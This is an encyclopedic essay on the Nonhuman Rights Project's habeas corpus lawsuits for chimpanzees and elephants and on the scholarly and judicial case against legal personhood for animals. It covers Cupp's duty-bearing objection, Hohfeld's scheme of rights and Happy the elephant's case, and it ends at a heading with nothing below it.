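# Critics of the Nonhuman Rights Project and the case against legal personhood for animals and machines

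## What the Nonhuman Rights Project asks of courts, and what a legal person is

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) is an American nonprofit that goes to court on behalf of captive animals, mainly chimpanzees and elephants, and asks judges to recognise them as legal persons. A legal person is an entity that can legally hold rights or duties of its own. American law treats humans and corporations as legal persons and animals as property. The lawyer Steven Wise founded the organisation and led its first lawsuits, filed in New York in late 2013.

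No American court has yet ordered an animal's release at the NhRP's request. The group's critics include judges and legal scholars. One prominent critic is Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, whose work a New York appeals court largely followed when it rejected the first chimpanzee case in 2014. Legislatures in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) later passed laws that forbid recognizing animals or artificial intelligence as legal persons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls these laws nonpersonhood statutes.

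### What a petition asks for

The NhRP uses habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court makes a custodian justify holding someone and frees the captive if the custodian cannot. Another party may apply on the captive's behalf, so an organisation can try to file for a chimpanzee. Two of the first chimpanzees were Tommy, who lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, New York, and Kiko, who lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, retells their cases in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), a written argument from someone who is not a party. He explains that the NhRP argued it was unlawful to hold the chimpanzees at all, without alleging cruelty or asking for better conditions.

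The remedy the NhRP seeks, transfer to a sanctuary, is more modest than that argument suggests. Colorado's highest court refused the writ partly because a transfer would only replace one form of confinement with another. Judge Keith Hiraoka (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, made the same point against a petition for two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, although his two colleagues on the panel noted that the petition also proposed a "rewilding" facility in Asia.

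### Two theories of the legal person

The older of the two leading theories is so widespread that the legal scholar Visa Kurki named it the orthodox view. It holds that a person is any holder of legal rights or duties. John Chipman Gray gave the classic statement in 1909, and John Salmond took the same view in his textbook. Both men said explicitly that either rights or duties are enough, so someone with rights and no duties is still, in Gray's phrase, "a person in the eye of the Law". A corporation is a person under this theory because it owns property, sues and owes debts, whether or not it has a mind. An elephant would also be a person if the law gave her a right.

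Infants are a harder case, because whether they are persons depends on what a right is. On the will theory, rights protect the choices of those who can make them. A newborn cannot make such choices and owes no legal duties, so the orthodox view implies that she is not a person, which no lawyer accepts. On the interest theory, rights protect interests. The newborn then has rights, but so does a dog, since anticruelty laws protect some of its interests. The dog should therefore be a person too, but judges deny that it is.

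Kurki answers with the bundle theory, which defines personhood as a cluster of separate legal "incidents", none of them necessary or sufficient for it. Some are active, such as the power to make contracts or the capacity to be held liable. Others are passive, such as protection of life and bodily liberty, the capacity to own property, the status of not being property, and standing as a victim under criminal law. An infant has many of the passive incidents and almost none of the active ones, while a corporation contracts, litigates and pays damages but has no body to protect. Both are persons, though their bundles overlap only in part. Animals have a few incidents, including anticruelty protection and, in some places, the benefit of a trust, but too few to count as persons. Kurki therefore treats legal personality as a matter of degree in the chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights*.

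What the NhRP is asking for depends on which theory of personhood one adopts. On the orthodox view, an elephant would become a person the moment a court granted her a right to bodily liberty. A judge who refuses the right because she is not a person is therefore reasoning in a circle, unless he relies on some further test of personhood. On the bundle theory, a court could in principle let her challenge her captivity and leave open whether she is a person overall. Judges have mostly taken neither approach, and have instead required an animal to qualify as a person before they consider any argument about liberty. Some have added that only a being capable of duties can qualify. Liebman points out that Gray and Salmond required a capacity for rights or duties, not both.

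### The liberty argument and the equality argument

The NhRP's first argument starts from what habeas corpus is for. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. The common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case, protects bodily liberty, and habeas corpus is its means of doing so.
2. Bodily liberty matters to a being because the being is autonomous and can direct its own life.
3. Practical autonomy is enough for the right. Wise's test is roughly that a being wants things, acts on purpose to get them and has some sense of self.
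4. Chimpanzees and elephants have practical autonomy.
5. They therefore hold the right, and whoever confines them must justify it in court.

The NhRP devotes most of its evidence to the fourth premise, which its opponents have had least need to contest. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), Justice Elizabeth Welch, dissenting, called the scientific evidence on chimpanzees considerable and "seemingly undisputed". She concluded from it that they plan, grieve and know themselves. She also retold the story of Bruno, a caged chimpanzee who had learned some sign language. When a visiting researcher asked for his name, he signed "KEY OUT". One anecdote from the person who witnessed it proves little about what a chimpanzee understands, but courts have not decided these cases on the animals' mental abilities. The NhRP lost in Hawaii even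 though the appeals judges had to assume that the facts in its petition were true, and two of the three wrote that they did not dispute the intelligence of elephants.

In the third premise, Wise holds that autonomy is *sufficient* for basic rights, not that it is necessary. The premise therefore doesn't exclude newborns, comatose adults or other animals that lack autonomy, because their rights can rest on some other ground. The legal scholar Gary Francione, for example, would extend personhood to any sentient animal, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences.

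The second argument, which philosophers call the argument from marginal cases, is about equality. Cupp (2017), in *Cognitively Impaired Humans, Intelligent Animals, and Legal Personhood*, sets it out in order to reject it. The law treats infants and adults with severe cognitive impairments as persons. It even treats a human born in a persistent vegetative state as a person, though such a human presumably has no capacity for autonomy. A typical adult chimpanzee may have more cognitive ability than any of these humans. According to the argument, if these humans have rights, equality requires that the chimpanzee have them too.

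The two arguments are harder to combine than they first appear. If autonomy is not necessary for rights, then the rights of a human who has none must have some other basis, and the chimpanzee's greater autonomy does not show that the chimpanzee has this other basis. The NhRP must also claim that only species is left to distinguish the two, and that species is an arbitrary ground for giving or withholding a basic right. Cupp denies that it is arbitrary, and much of the scholarly dispute is over this point.

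### The record in court

| Court | Year | Animals | Outcome | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Appellate Division | 2014 | Tommy, chimpanzee | Loss | Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties |
| New York, Appellate Division | 2017 | Tommy and Kiko, chimpanzees | Loss | Agreement with the 2014 reasoning |
| New York, Court of Appeals | 2022 | Happy, elephant | Loss, 5–2 | Habeas corpus protects human liberty |
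| Connecticut, Appellate Court | 2019 | Elephants | Loss | Elephants cannot bear legal duties |
| Connecticut, Appellate Court | 2020 | Elephants | Loss | Personhood again |
| Colorado, Supreme Court | January 2025 | Elephants | Loss | Elephants are not "persons" for habeas corpus |
| Michigan, Court of Appeals, then Supreme Court | October 2025, July 2026 | Seven chimpanzees | Loss; Supreme Court refused review, Justice Welch dissenting | Animals are property and cannot join a social contract |
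| Pennsylvania, Superior Court | October 2026 | Five elephants | Loss | "Person" in the habeas statute does not reach elephants |
| Hawaii, Intermediate Court of Appeals, then Supreme Court | January 2026; argument 9 November 2026 | Mari and Vaigai, elephants | Loss on appeal; no Supreme Court ruling by early December 2026 | "Person" in the habeas statute does not reach elephants |

The NhRP has lost nine times in six states, though the decisions are not independent. The 2017 New York court endorsed the 2014 decision. Hawaii's appeals court cited Michigan's for the history of the word "person", and the Pennsylvania trial judge relied partly on what courts elsewhere had held. The NhRP has persuaded individual judges. Fahey wrote sympathetically in 2018, two of his former colleagues dissented in Happy's case, and Welch would have heard the Michigan appeal.

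### The objection from the word "person"

The simplest judicial answer to the NhRP is that animals are property, which a court can say without a theory of rights. A Pennsylvania panel said it most plainly on 5 October 2026 in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, a case about five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo. "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ," wrote Judge Kunselman (2026). (A chattel is a movable piece of property, and the Great Writ is habeas corpus.) The panel cancelled oral argument and adopted the opinion that the trial judge, Mary McGinley, had delivered from the bench.

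McGinley began with the state's habeas statute, which allows an application by or on behalf of "any person" restrained of liberty but does not define "person". She turned to Pennsylvania's general act on reading statutes, where "person" includes corporations, partnerships, trusts, several other kinds of organisation and any "natural person". That act does not define "natural person", but she took "natural" to distinguish living persons from corporate ones, and *Black's Law Dictionary* and Merriam-Webster both equate a person with a human being. An elephant is neither a listed organisation nor a human. McGinley concluded that the elephants had no standing, so their case could not reach a hearing on its merits, and that any change was a matter for the legislature.

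This reasoning is hard to fault as an account of what Pennsylvania's legislators meant by "person", but much weaker as an account of what the law could recognise. The statutory list names many nonhumans and opens with "includes", a word that ordinarily leaves room for more, so the exclusion of elephants rests on dictionary definitions. Those definitions record how people use a word, which cannot settle whether judges should extend a common-law right. In the sentence about chattels, Kunselman assumes the legal status that the NhRP wants to change. American law has also not always treated property and person as exclusive categories. Liebman cites an 1859 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" whom the government could prosecute for mail theft, even though the law still treated her as property and gave her none of the protections of personhood. The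 Pennsylvania decision is also non-precedential, so it does not bind later panels.

The NhRP's best reply to the textual objection, which it made to Hawaii's appeals court, was that the habeas statute only regulates procedure and that "person" in it is a placeholder. It argued that who holds the right to liberty is a question for the common law, which judges may develop. Hiraoka answered for the court that judges must give every word of a statute some effect, and that a complete statutory remedy replaces the common-law one. He added that, in any case, the old common-law writ was also only for persons. He found that other Hawaii law confirmed the ordinary meaning of "person", including a 1980 decision that a dolphin was not "any other person" under a defence to theft. Jake Davis, in *Our Case for Elephant Rights in Hawai‘i Continues*, objects on the NhRP's behalf that such a ruling stops judges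 from developing the common law just when scientific findings give them a reason to do so.

A Michigan appeals court based the same objection on precedent. Writing for the panel in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Judge Ackerman (2025) relied on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who traced human ownership of animals to the Book of Genesis, and on two Michigan cases from 1888 and 1893 about owning wild game and dogs. The panel saw no exception for "intelligent" animals and thought that one would have "no natural stopping point" (quoted by CBS News). It held that only the state's Supreme Court could change the rule, and added that it would not change the rule even if it could, because chimpanzees cannot give up some of their liberty in exchange for the protection of law.

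On 17 July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined in a single sentence to review the case. The refusal leaves the panel's published opinion standing as binding law in Michigan, though it is not a ruling that the panel was right. Welch replied to the panel that neither of the old cases had anything to do with habeas corpus, and she doubted that Blackstone's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026), filed three weeks after the refusal, adds an example of the court abandoning an inherited rule, as the group's lawyers want it to do again. In 1960 the court threw out a rule that let husbands, but not wives, recover damages for the loss of a spouse's companionship, and it criticised "blind adherence" to worn-out precedent.

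Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have lived at the Honolulu Zoo since 1982 and 1992 respectively, according to the ABA Journal's *Hawaii Supreme Court will hear case seeking freedom for elephants*. By the NhRP's count, it is only the third state high court to hear argument on an animal's right to liberty. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that on 9 November Davis asked the justices to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they should leave their 1.5-acre enclosure. A win would not by itself free them, but it would require the zoo to defend their captivity on the merits, which no zoo in the cases above has yet had to do.

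## The objection that rights belong to a community able to bear duties

The duty-bearing objection holds that legal personhood belongs only to beings of a kind that can normally answer for legal duties. This gives judges a reason to limit personhood to humans under the common law, which simply defining "person" as a human being does not. Richard Cupp is the objection's leading academic defender. Three appeals courts cited his work when they ruled against the NhRP. Two were New York courts, in *Lavery I* (2014) and *Lavery II* (2017), named after Tommy's owner. The third was a Connecticut court, in the elephant case *Commerford* (2019).

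### From law reviews to the courts

Cupp (2009), in *Moving Beyond Animal Rights*, described his critique as contractualist. The social contract is the idea that government and legal rights rest on an agreement in which people accept duties in return for protection. He argued that reformers should build on that idea, and on human responsibility for animals, instead of creating new rights. In 2013 he applied the argument to comparisons between chimpanzees and young children, and in 2017 to comparisons with cognitively impaired adults. Over time he relied less on the social contract. Cupp (2022), in *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief*, written for the case of Happy the elephant, argued that the link between rights and accountability "does not require reference to the social contract".

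Peters (2014) adopted the earlier version in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (*Lavery I*), writing for a unanimous panel of five judges. She accepted that the lack of precedent for granting habeas corpus to an animal did not settle the case, because the remedy is flexible. But she reasoned, citing Cupp's 2009 and 2013 articles, that society extends rights in exchange for its members' agreement to take on responsibilities. Because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for their actions, she thought it inappropriate to give them a right to liberty.

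Peters also quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which misquoted Salmond's "rights or duties" as "rights *and* duties". Wise (2017) checked ten editions of Salmond and reports in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* that the dictionary's editors promised a correction. The error undermines Peters's use of the dictionary, but not her argument about reciprocity.

In 2015 a Manhattan judge ordered Stony Brook University to justify its detention of two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, the judge declined to decide whether they were persons solely because she believed that *Lavery I* bound her. *Focusing on Human Responsibility Rather than Legal Personhood for Nonhuman Animals* (Cupp, 2016) reports that she also thought the question was one for the legislature or the state's highest court.

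### The argument in premises

In its mature form, Cupp's argument runs:

1. Legal rights presuppose a community whose members can normally answer for legal duties.
2. No animal meets that norm.
3. Humans who cannot bear duties are persons because they belong to the human community.

Cupp concludes that every human is a legal person and that no animal should be. His first premise concerns only what he calls "strong" rights, which the holder can assert in court as a legal person. He sets aside "soft" rights, the protections that officials enforce on an animal's behalf, so anticruelty laws do not refute his argument.

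The three premises do not yet exclude anyone from legal personhood. Membership of the human community could be enough to make an infant a person, but there could be other ways to qualify, and Wise proposes autonomy as one. Cupp therefore also needs to show that membership is the only way. Much of his evidence explains why the law includes all humans, which the NhRP does not dispute.

### Whether rights presuppose a contract

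Wise objects that Peters got the social contract backwards. In Wise's account, people surrender some freedoms and the government takes on responsibilities in return, so the contract limits the state and sets no test for holding rights. This account is too one-sided. In *Commerford*, the Connecticut judges quoted their own supreme court's description of people who "relinquish certain individual liberties" for mutual protection. Locke, on whom that description draws, also thought people had duties to one another before any government existed.

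The social contract is harder to apply to outsiders. The NhRP replied to Cupp that a social contract creates citizens, not persons, and that habeas corpus has long protected people who were never party to one. Wise cites the foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, whose petitions the US Supreme Court allowed in 2004, and an enslaved person whom a Connecticut court freed in 1837. Cupp calls the distinction between citizens and persons a red herring, and says that noncitizens have some responsibilities when they deal with American society. This is a good answer, but it no longer relies on a contract, because a foreign prisoner has agreed to nothing. He is like a citizen in that a court can try him for what he does.

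Contract theory may not exclude animals. Wise notes that T. M. Scanlon, a leading contractualist, allows for their inclusion. Ewasiuk, in *Escape Routes*, looks to modern social contract theory for a way to extend habeas corpus to animals.

Without the contract, Cupp relies on American political tradition. He quotes Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, Washington's Farewell Address, and the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which the United States and other countries adopted in 1948 and which calls each individual's fulfilment of duty "a prerequisite to the rights of all". These texts show that Americans have long linked rights with duties. But none of their writers was considering whether a being without duties could have a right, and the Declaration's sentence, taken literally, would deny rights to infants.

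### The dispute over Hohfeld

The NhRP's most technical reply draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He distinguished four of them and paired each with its correlative, the position another party must then hold.

| The holder has | The other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | A lender can demand repayment, and the borrower must pay |
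| A privilege | No claim that the holder act otherwise | An owner may walk across her own field, and her neighbour cannot object |
| A power | A liability to a change in legal position | An employer can dismiss a worker, who then loses the job |
| An immunity | A disability, meaning no power to make the change | Citizens have free speech, and the legislature cannot validly abolish it |

In each pair of correlatives, the two positions belong to different parties. A lender's claim implies a duty for the borrower and none for the lender. When Peters wrote of "the correlative rights and duties that attach to legal personhood", she treated a right and its correlative as if both had to belong to the same being. If Tommy had a right not to live in a cage, the correlative duty would fall on his owner.

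Wise classes bodily liberty as an immunity, like freedom from slavery, and argues that an immunity correlates with no duty. That classification is debatable, because locking a cage is a physical act, and a strict follower of Hohfeld might call freedom from it a claim, matched by a duty not to confine. But Wise's argument does not depend on the classification, because even then the duty would be the owner's, not the animal's.

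Cupp's first answer is that Hohfeld's scheme describes the rights that persons have and cannot show who is a person, because Hohfeld presupposed persons when he wrote that legal relations hold between human beings. Wise replies that Hohfeld's assumptions about who holds rights do not affect how the scheme works. He adds that Hohfeld knew the law of his day did not count some humans, namely foetuses, as persons.

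The other answer appears in the brief that the *Lavery II* court discussed, *Letter-Brief of Amicus Curiae Richard L. Cupp Jr*. Cupp grants that "not every specific right needs to correlate with a specific duty" and places the connection between rights and duties in the foundations of society as a whole. The first premise is then no longer a claim about the logic of rights. Hohfeld's scheme refutes the idea that nobody can hold a right without bearing a duty, but it leaves open the view that a legal system should reserve rights for a community of accountable beings. That view needs a moral or political defence.

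### Whether chimpanzees can bear duties

The NhRP's main position, as in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition for Habeas Corpus*, is that a capacity for duties is irrelevant to habeas corpus. It has also argued that chimpanzees have this capacity. Its first brief for Tommy, in 2013, described chimpanzees who ostracise those that break social norms and who object when a companion gets a better reward for the same task. They also make fair offers in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. After *Lavery I*, the group added about sixty pages of expert affidavits and told the court that Tommy "can shoulder duties and responsibilities" among chimpanzees and in mixed groups with humans.

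Wise complains that Peters treated chimpanzees' inability to bear duties as common knowledge, without evidence and although neither side had argued the point. The claim that neither side had argued it is doubtful, since Cupp quotes a passage about "moral agency" from the NhRP's own 2013 brief. Cupp's more important reply is that a *sense* of responsibility differs from legal accountability. Ants could be said to have something like a sense of responsibility. When a chimpanzee at the Los Angeles Zoo beat a baby chimpanzee to death in 2012, surely no prosecutor considered charging it. Cupp also mentions a joke on a poster in Wise's home office, that the NhRP's lawyers may be the only ones on earth "whose clients are always innocent".

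Cupp has the stronger argument on this premise. An animal can behave fairly towards its companions without understanding a general rule, knowing that the rule applies to it, or answering to strangers for breaking it. The affidavits could help a court decide whether chimpanzees have the beginnings of morality, but Peters asked whether the law could hold them responsible.

### Humans who cannot bear duties

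Many humans cannot bear duties either. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe raised this problem in a 2015 letter supporting the NhRP's request to appeal *Lavery I*. He noted that a court cannot adopt the will theory and also make holding rights the test of personhood, because infants and comatose adults would then not be persons. In 2018, when New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal, Judge Fahey wrote that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties, yet nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for them. He thought judges should ask whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty, not whether it fits a definition of "person".

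Under Cupp's human-community account, an infant is a person because she belongs to a community in which accountability is the norm, whatever she can do herself. These objections therefore do not defeat his argument, as they would if he tested each person individually. Both *Lavery* opinions reason the same way. In a footnote to *Lavery I*, Peters wrote that humans "collectively" have the ability to bear legal responsibility, and the *Lavery II* judges answered the NhRP's examples by saying that infants and comatose people are still "members of the human community".

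His hardest case is *Care and Protection of Beth*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1992. Beth was about three months old when the straps of her seat wrapped around her neck in a car accident and cut off her oxygen, leaving her in an irreversible coma. Her guardian wanted doctors to resuscitate her if her heart stopped, and argued that treatment could not offend the dignity of a child with no awareness. The judges rejected this argument, holding that incompetent people are entitled to "the same respect, dignity and freedom of choice" as others. They asked what Beth would choose, decided that she would refuse resuscitation, and upheld an order against it.

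Cupp takes the case as proof that personhood rests on humanity and not on mental ability. The case does show that American judges do not require mental ability, but it is also a clear example of a right without any corresponding duty, held by someone who had never been able to bear one and never would be. The judges had no reason to ask whether a nonhuman could have such a right. They also had to attribute a choice to a child who could not make one, and Wise points out that Gray saw no essential difference between attributing a human will to such a person and attributing one to an animal.

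Cupp also argues that cases like Beth's are rare. He sorts most impaired adults into three categories: those who are expected to recover, such as someone knocked unconscious; those who had normal autonomy and permanently lost it; and those who have some autonomy now, including most people with intellectual disabilities. According to figures he cites, 85 per cent of people with intellectual disabilities have a mild condition and under 2 per cent a profound one. The categories are a fair reason not to rank disabled people beside chimpanzees, but they do not answer the argument from marginal cases, which requires only one human who has never had autonomy. Cupp concedes that the comparison is "somewhat less unwieldy" for that small group, and for them he relies on membership alone.

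### Corporations, rivers and a chimpanzee in Argentina

Critics who tie personhood to the human community must explain why corporations, which are not human, can be legal persons. Cupp answers with the proxy account, which treats a corporation as only a vehicle for the rights and duties of the people behind it. Peters reasoned more simply that corporations may have rights because they bear legal duties. Either explanation covers an ordinary company, which can sign a contract and pay damages through its human officers. An elephant can do neither, so corporate personhood gives the NhRP little direct help.

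Wise's foreign examples are harder for this objection to explain. A 2012 agreement gave legal personality to New Zealand's Whanganui River, and Indian courts have recognised a Hindu idol and the Sikh scripture as persons. One could call all of these proxies for the communities that revere them, but then almost anything humans value would count as a proxy. Cecilia, a chimpanzee whom a court in Mendoza, Argentina, declared a "non-human legal person" in 2016, cannot be explained this way, because the judge granted habeas corpus and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil for her own sake. Foreign rulings do not bind American judges, but this one shows that a working legal system can give an animal this right without first finding that she can bear duties.

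### The charge of speciesism

Critics say that the human-community account is speciesism, an arbitrary preference for one's own species. Dorf (2014) makes this charge in detail in *NY Court Mishandles Misguided Lawsuit Seeking Personhood Status for Chimps*, although he thought the NhRP's lawsuit a strategic mistake. In his 2013 article, Cupp first defends children's rights by appealing to a child's potential to become responsible. Dorf objects that potential would also protect a zygote, and that some disabled children have none. Cupp then appeals to the fact that children are human. Dorf concludes that neither the article nor *Lavery I* really depends on reciprocity, and that both rest on the claim that animals lack rights because they are not human.

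Cupp's reply draws on the philosopher Carl Cohen, who argued that humans and animals differ in kind. Cohen held that rights arise and apply only in "the human moral world", and that disability does not expel anyone from it, because moral capacity is a feature of humanity rather than a test for individual humans. The first claim is weak by itself, since humans also invented the concept of cruelty, which applies to the treatment of dogs. Cupp develops the second claim, arguing that rights depend on the norm of a being's kind and that humans are the only known kind whose norm is accountability. He distinguishes this view from racism by arguing that race has no bearing on the capacity to live under law.

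Cupp uses Neanderthals to show that he isn't just favouring *Homo sapiens*. Scientists often class them as a separate species of human, and he writes that if some were alive today, they might well meet the norm of accountability and qualify as legal persons. This is a real answer to the charge of circularity, because he bases personhood on a property that another species could have. It also makes species membership less important than Cohen's language suggests. A community of Neanderthals would qualify because of what its members could normally do, and their infants would qualify through them.

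The difficulty is choosing the relevant kind. Wise observes that accountable humans also belong to broader groups, such as primates and mammals, and to narrower ones, such as humans with an IQ above 60. Cupp's norm rules out the broader groups, since most primates and mammals cannot answer for legal duties, but it does not rule out the narrower ones, which meet the norm better than humanity as a whole does. Cupp therefore needs a reason besides the norm to include Beth. He argues that impaired humans are other people's parents, children and siblings, and that anyone could become impaired. Those are strong reasons to protect every human, but they have little bearing on whether to exclude a chimpanzee.

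Wise borrows a deeper objection from the philosopher James Rachels, who held that judging by kind means treating an individual according to the qualities of *other* individuals. On a strict reading of the norm, a chimpanzee that could understand and obey the law would still not be a person, because chimpanzees normally lack that ability. Cupp avoids this case by adding that no animal, however intelligent, has ever met the standard. That is true as far as anyone knows, but it makes the individual's ability relevant again.

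Dorf would instead match each right to the capacity it protects. Voting requires some understanding of politics, so a four-year-old cannot vote, but a four-year-old can suffer and so has a right against abuse. On this approach, the ability to bear duties has no obvious bearing on a right to leave a cage. Cupp agrees that abilities help determine *which* rights a person has, and notes that someone with a severe impairment may not be competent to drive. But he insists that the law must first decide who is a person, and should do so by community membership. He can cite much American law that includes humans on that basis. Excluding every other animal, however, rests on the moral premise that belonging to an accountable kind matters more than what captivity does to the individual, which the NhRP and its allies reject.

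## The predicted harm to humans and the law, and welfare law as the alternative

A judge who accepts that an elephant could in principle hold rights might still refuse to recognise any because of the consequences. Critics predict that recognising animal rights would weaken the protection of humans with severe cognitive impairments and disrupt farming, research and pet ownership. They add that these risks are unnecessary, since legislatures can protect animals by strengthening welfare law.

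### The danger to impaired humans

The dilution argument is a forecast about cause and effect:

1. Courts recognise some animals as persons because of those animals' cognitive abilities.
2. Judges and the public come to think of cognitive ability as what makes anyone a person.
3. Over many years, they give less protection to humans who have little cognitive ability.

Cupp accepts that the NhRP hopes to raise the status of intelligent animals without lowering anyone else's, and he concedes that the sky "would not immediately fall" if courts treated chimpanzees as persons. But he fears a slow, unintended change in attitudes.

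He draws on two early responses to Wise's book *Rattling the Cage*. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, warned in 2000 that without a "bright line" between animals and humans, people might end up treating humans as badly as they treat animals. Laurence Tribe, who admired Wise's project, objected more narrowly in 2001 to one theory of why impaired humans have rights. If infants and comatose people have rights only because others choose to grant them, he argued, then someone must also decide about people who are "three-quarters of the way to such a condition". He called the possibilities "genocidal and horrific". Tribe later supported the NhRP in court, so he evidently did not think that freeing a chimpanzee had to lead to such outcomes.

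Wise replied in 2002 that his test does not make autonomy necessary for rights. But he did not accept that being human is enough, so Cupp asks what else gives rights to humans who lack autonomy. If it is dignity, Cupp sees no reason why only humans and intelligent animals should have it. If it is the capacity to suffer, many more animals qualify, while a permanently comatose infant who feels nothing does not. Wise had already argued that equality with severely impaired humans supports rights for dogs and African grey parrots. Cupp answers that if the comparison is with a child born into a permanent vegetative state, it is hard to say which animals would not qualify.

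This is a good objection to Wise's theory, but it gives the forecast little support, because it shows that many more animals might gain rights, not that any human would lose them. A court also need not adopt Wise's theory. It could keep the present rule that every human is a person and add autonomy as a separate way for an animal to qualify. The NhRP accepted that rule in its first brief for Tommy and called it laudable. The forecast then depends on whether people who had used a cognitive test for elephants would start applying it to one another.

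Cupp's evidence that they would is indirect. He notes that American authorities often sterilised people with cognitive impairments before the Second World War, and that their legal rights are recent and still insecure. He quotes the disability scholar Gerald O'Brien, who thinks the argument from marginal cases may "unwittingly dehumanize" the people it mentions. He also cites the philosopher Peter Singer, a prominent supporter of the lawsuits, who has written that killing a chimpanzee is worse than killing a human whose congenital disability prevents him from ever being a person in Singer's sense. Singer's view shows that someone can compare humans with animals and conclude that some humans matter less. But he reached it through philosophical argument, before any court had considered freeing a chimpanzee.

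The history of sterilisation also counts against the forecast. American law then drew a firm line between humans and all other animals, but the line did not protect the people who were sterilised. Liebman proposes that the harm comes from keeping such a line, because a culture with a category of beings it may treat violently will eventually put disfavoured humans into it. He cites politicians who call migrants animals. His evidence is no more direct than Cupp's, since people could use that insult whatever the legal status of elephants.

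Cupp's forecast would be clearly confirmed if a court freed an animal because of its intelligence and later cited that decision to reduce an impaired human's rights. A lasting fall in public support for disability rights after such a ruling would also support the forecast, while decades without either would count against it. One place to look is Argentina, where a judge freed the chimpanzee Cecilia in 2016, but Cupp cites no country where the predicted erosion has happened. Such rulings are few and recent, and his forecast covers many years, so the lack of cases proves little so far. The risk gives judges a good reason to say explicitly that no human's rights depend on intelligence, but a much weaker reason to refuse an animal a hearing.

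### Happy's case and the fear of disruption

Happy, an Asian elephant, was captured in the wild when she was about a year old and arrived at the Bronx Zoo in 1977. She lived for 25 years with another elephant, Grumpy, until two others attacked Grumpy and the zoo euthanised her. A later companion died in 2006. Happy then lived alone in an enclosure of about an acre, next to Patty, an elephant she did not get along with. In 2018 the NhRP asked the courts to move Happy to a sanctuary.

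New York's highest court refused to grant Happy habeas corpus on 14 June 2022, by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore, in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny*, held that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". She also predicted that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", threatening property rights, agriculture and medical research and calling into question the keeping of pets and service animals. She said that judges would have no standard for deciding which species qualify, who may sue for them or when confinement is unjust, and that farmers, police forces and pet owners would have to answer large numbers of petitions. The court refused in December to hear the case again (*Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., etc. v James J. Breheny, etc*, 2022).

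Cupp had made the same prediction in 2017. He quoted the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who observed that an animal without some sense of self could not hunt, defend itself or flee. If so, almost any animal might pass the test of practical autonomy. Cupp also quoted the NhRP's goal to "breach the legal wall" between humans and all other animals. The Manhattan judge in the Hercules and Leo case had said that the worry about a flood of litigation was no reason to deny relief. Cupp traced her wording to a dissent in an older case, in which the majority had thought it proper to consider "staggering implications".

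Judge Rowan Wilson, who has since become Chief Judge (Nonhuman Rights Project, *Five Highlights of the Happy the Elephant Dissents*), thought these fears preposterous. He would have sent the case back for a hearing, at which a judge would weigh the value of the confinement to Happy, the zoo and society against the value of releasing her. He thought the zoo's interest in keeping her was slight, because it had decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants. He suggested that another zoo might win, such as the San Diego Zoo, which keeps elephants together in its 1,800-acre safari park.

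In reply, Wilson also cited the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man whom an English court freed on a habeas petition in 1772. Thousands of other people were then enslaved in England, but only two gained their freedom in habeas proceedings the following year, both through settlements. This is only partly reassuring, because the NhRP brings cases in state after state and would have every reason to use a victory. Wilson's better point is that judges routinely decline to carry a principle to its logical conclusion. In 2021 his court let a grandmother recover damages for the distress of seeing her grandchild killed, without extending the same right to every bystander.

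His attempt to exclude farm animals and pets is less convincing. He argued that they have been bred for life with humans, so confinement does not harm them as it harms a wild elephant. DiFiore asked about pigs and chickens, which farmers routinely keep in conditions "far more restrictive" than Happy's. Breeding may make an animal tolerate people, but that does not show it can tolerate a cage where it can hardly move. If severe suffering in captivity justifies a hearing, some farm animals have a strong claim to one. A judge could still rule for the farmer after weighing the value of food production, but the farmer would first have to defend the case.

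The majority was therefore right that the principle applies beyond elephants. It was less persuasive when it treated this as a reason not to examine Happy's confinement, because the harm a ruling does depends partly on whether the practices it disrupts are defensible. Wilson asked whether Somerset's case would have been judged badly in hindsight if it had produced a flood of petitions that freed people from unjust confinement. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, wrote that Happy's captivity "serves no purpose upon which society depends". She would have ordered Happy's transfer to a 2,300-acre sanctuary in California without a further hearing.

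Both opinions also bear on the dilution argument. DiFiore warned of "perilous implications" if judges used science to decide who deserves liberty. Wilson, who was trying to help an elephant, wrote that society gives rights to children and disabled people "simply because we, as a society, want to". This is close to the idea that alarmed Tribe in 2001. Wilson did not propose to take rights from anyone, and said that humans should have greater rights than elephants. But a ruling that based impaired humans' rights on society's wishes would make those rights less secure than a ruling that affirmed them as settled.

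### Whether judges should leave the matter to legislatures

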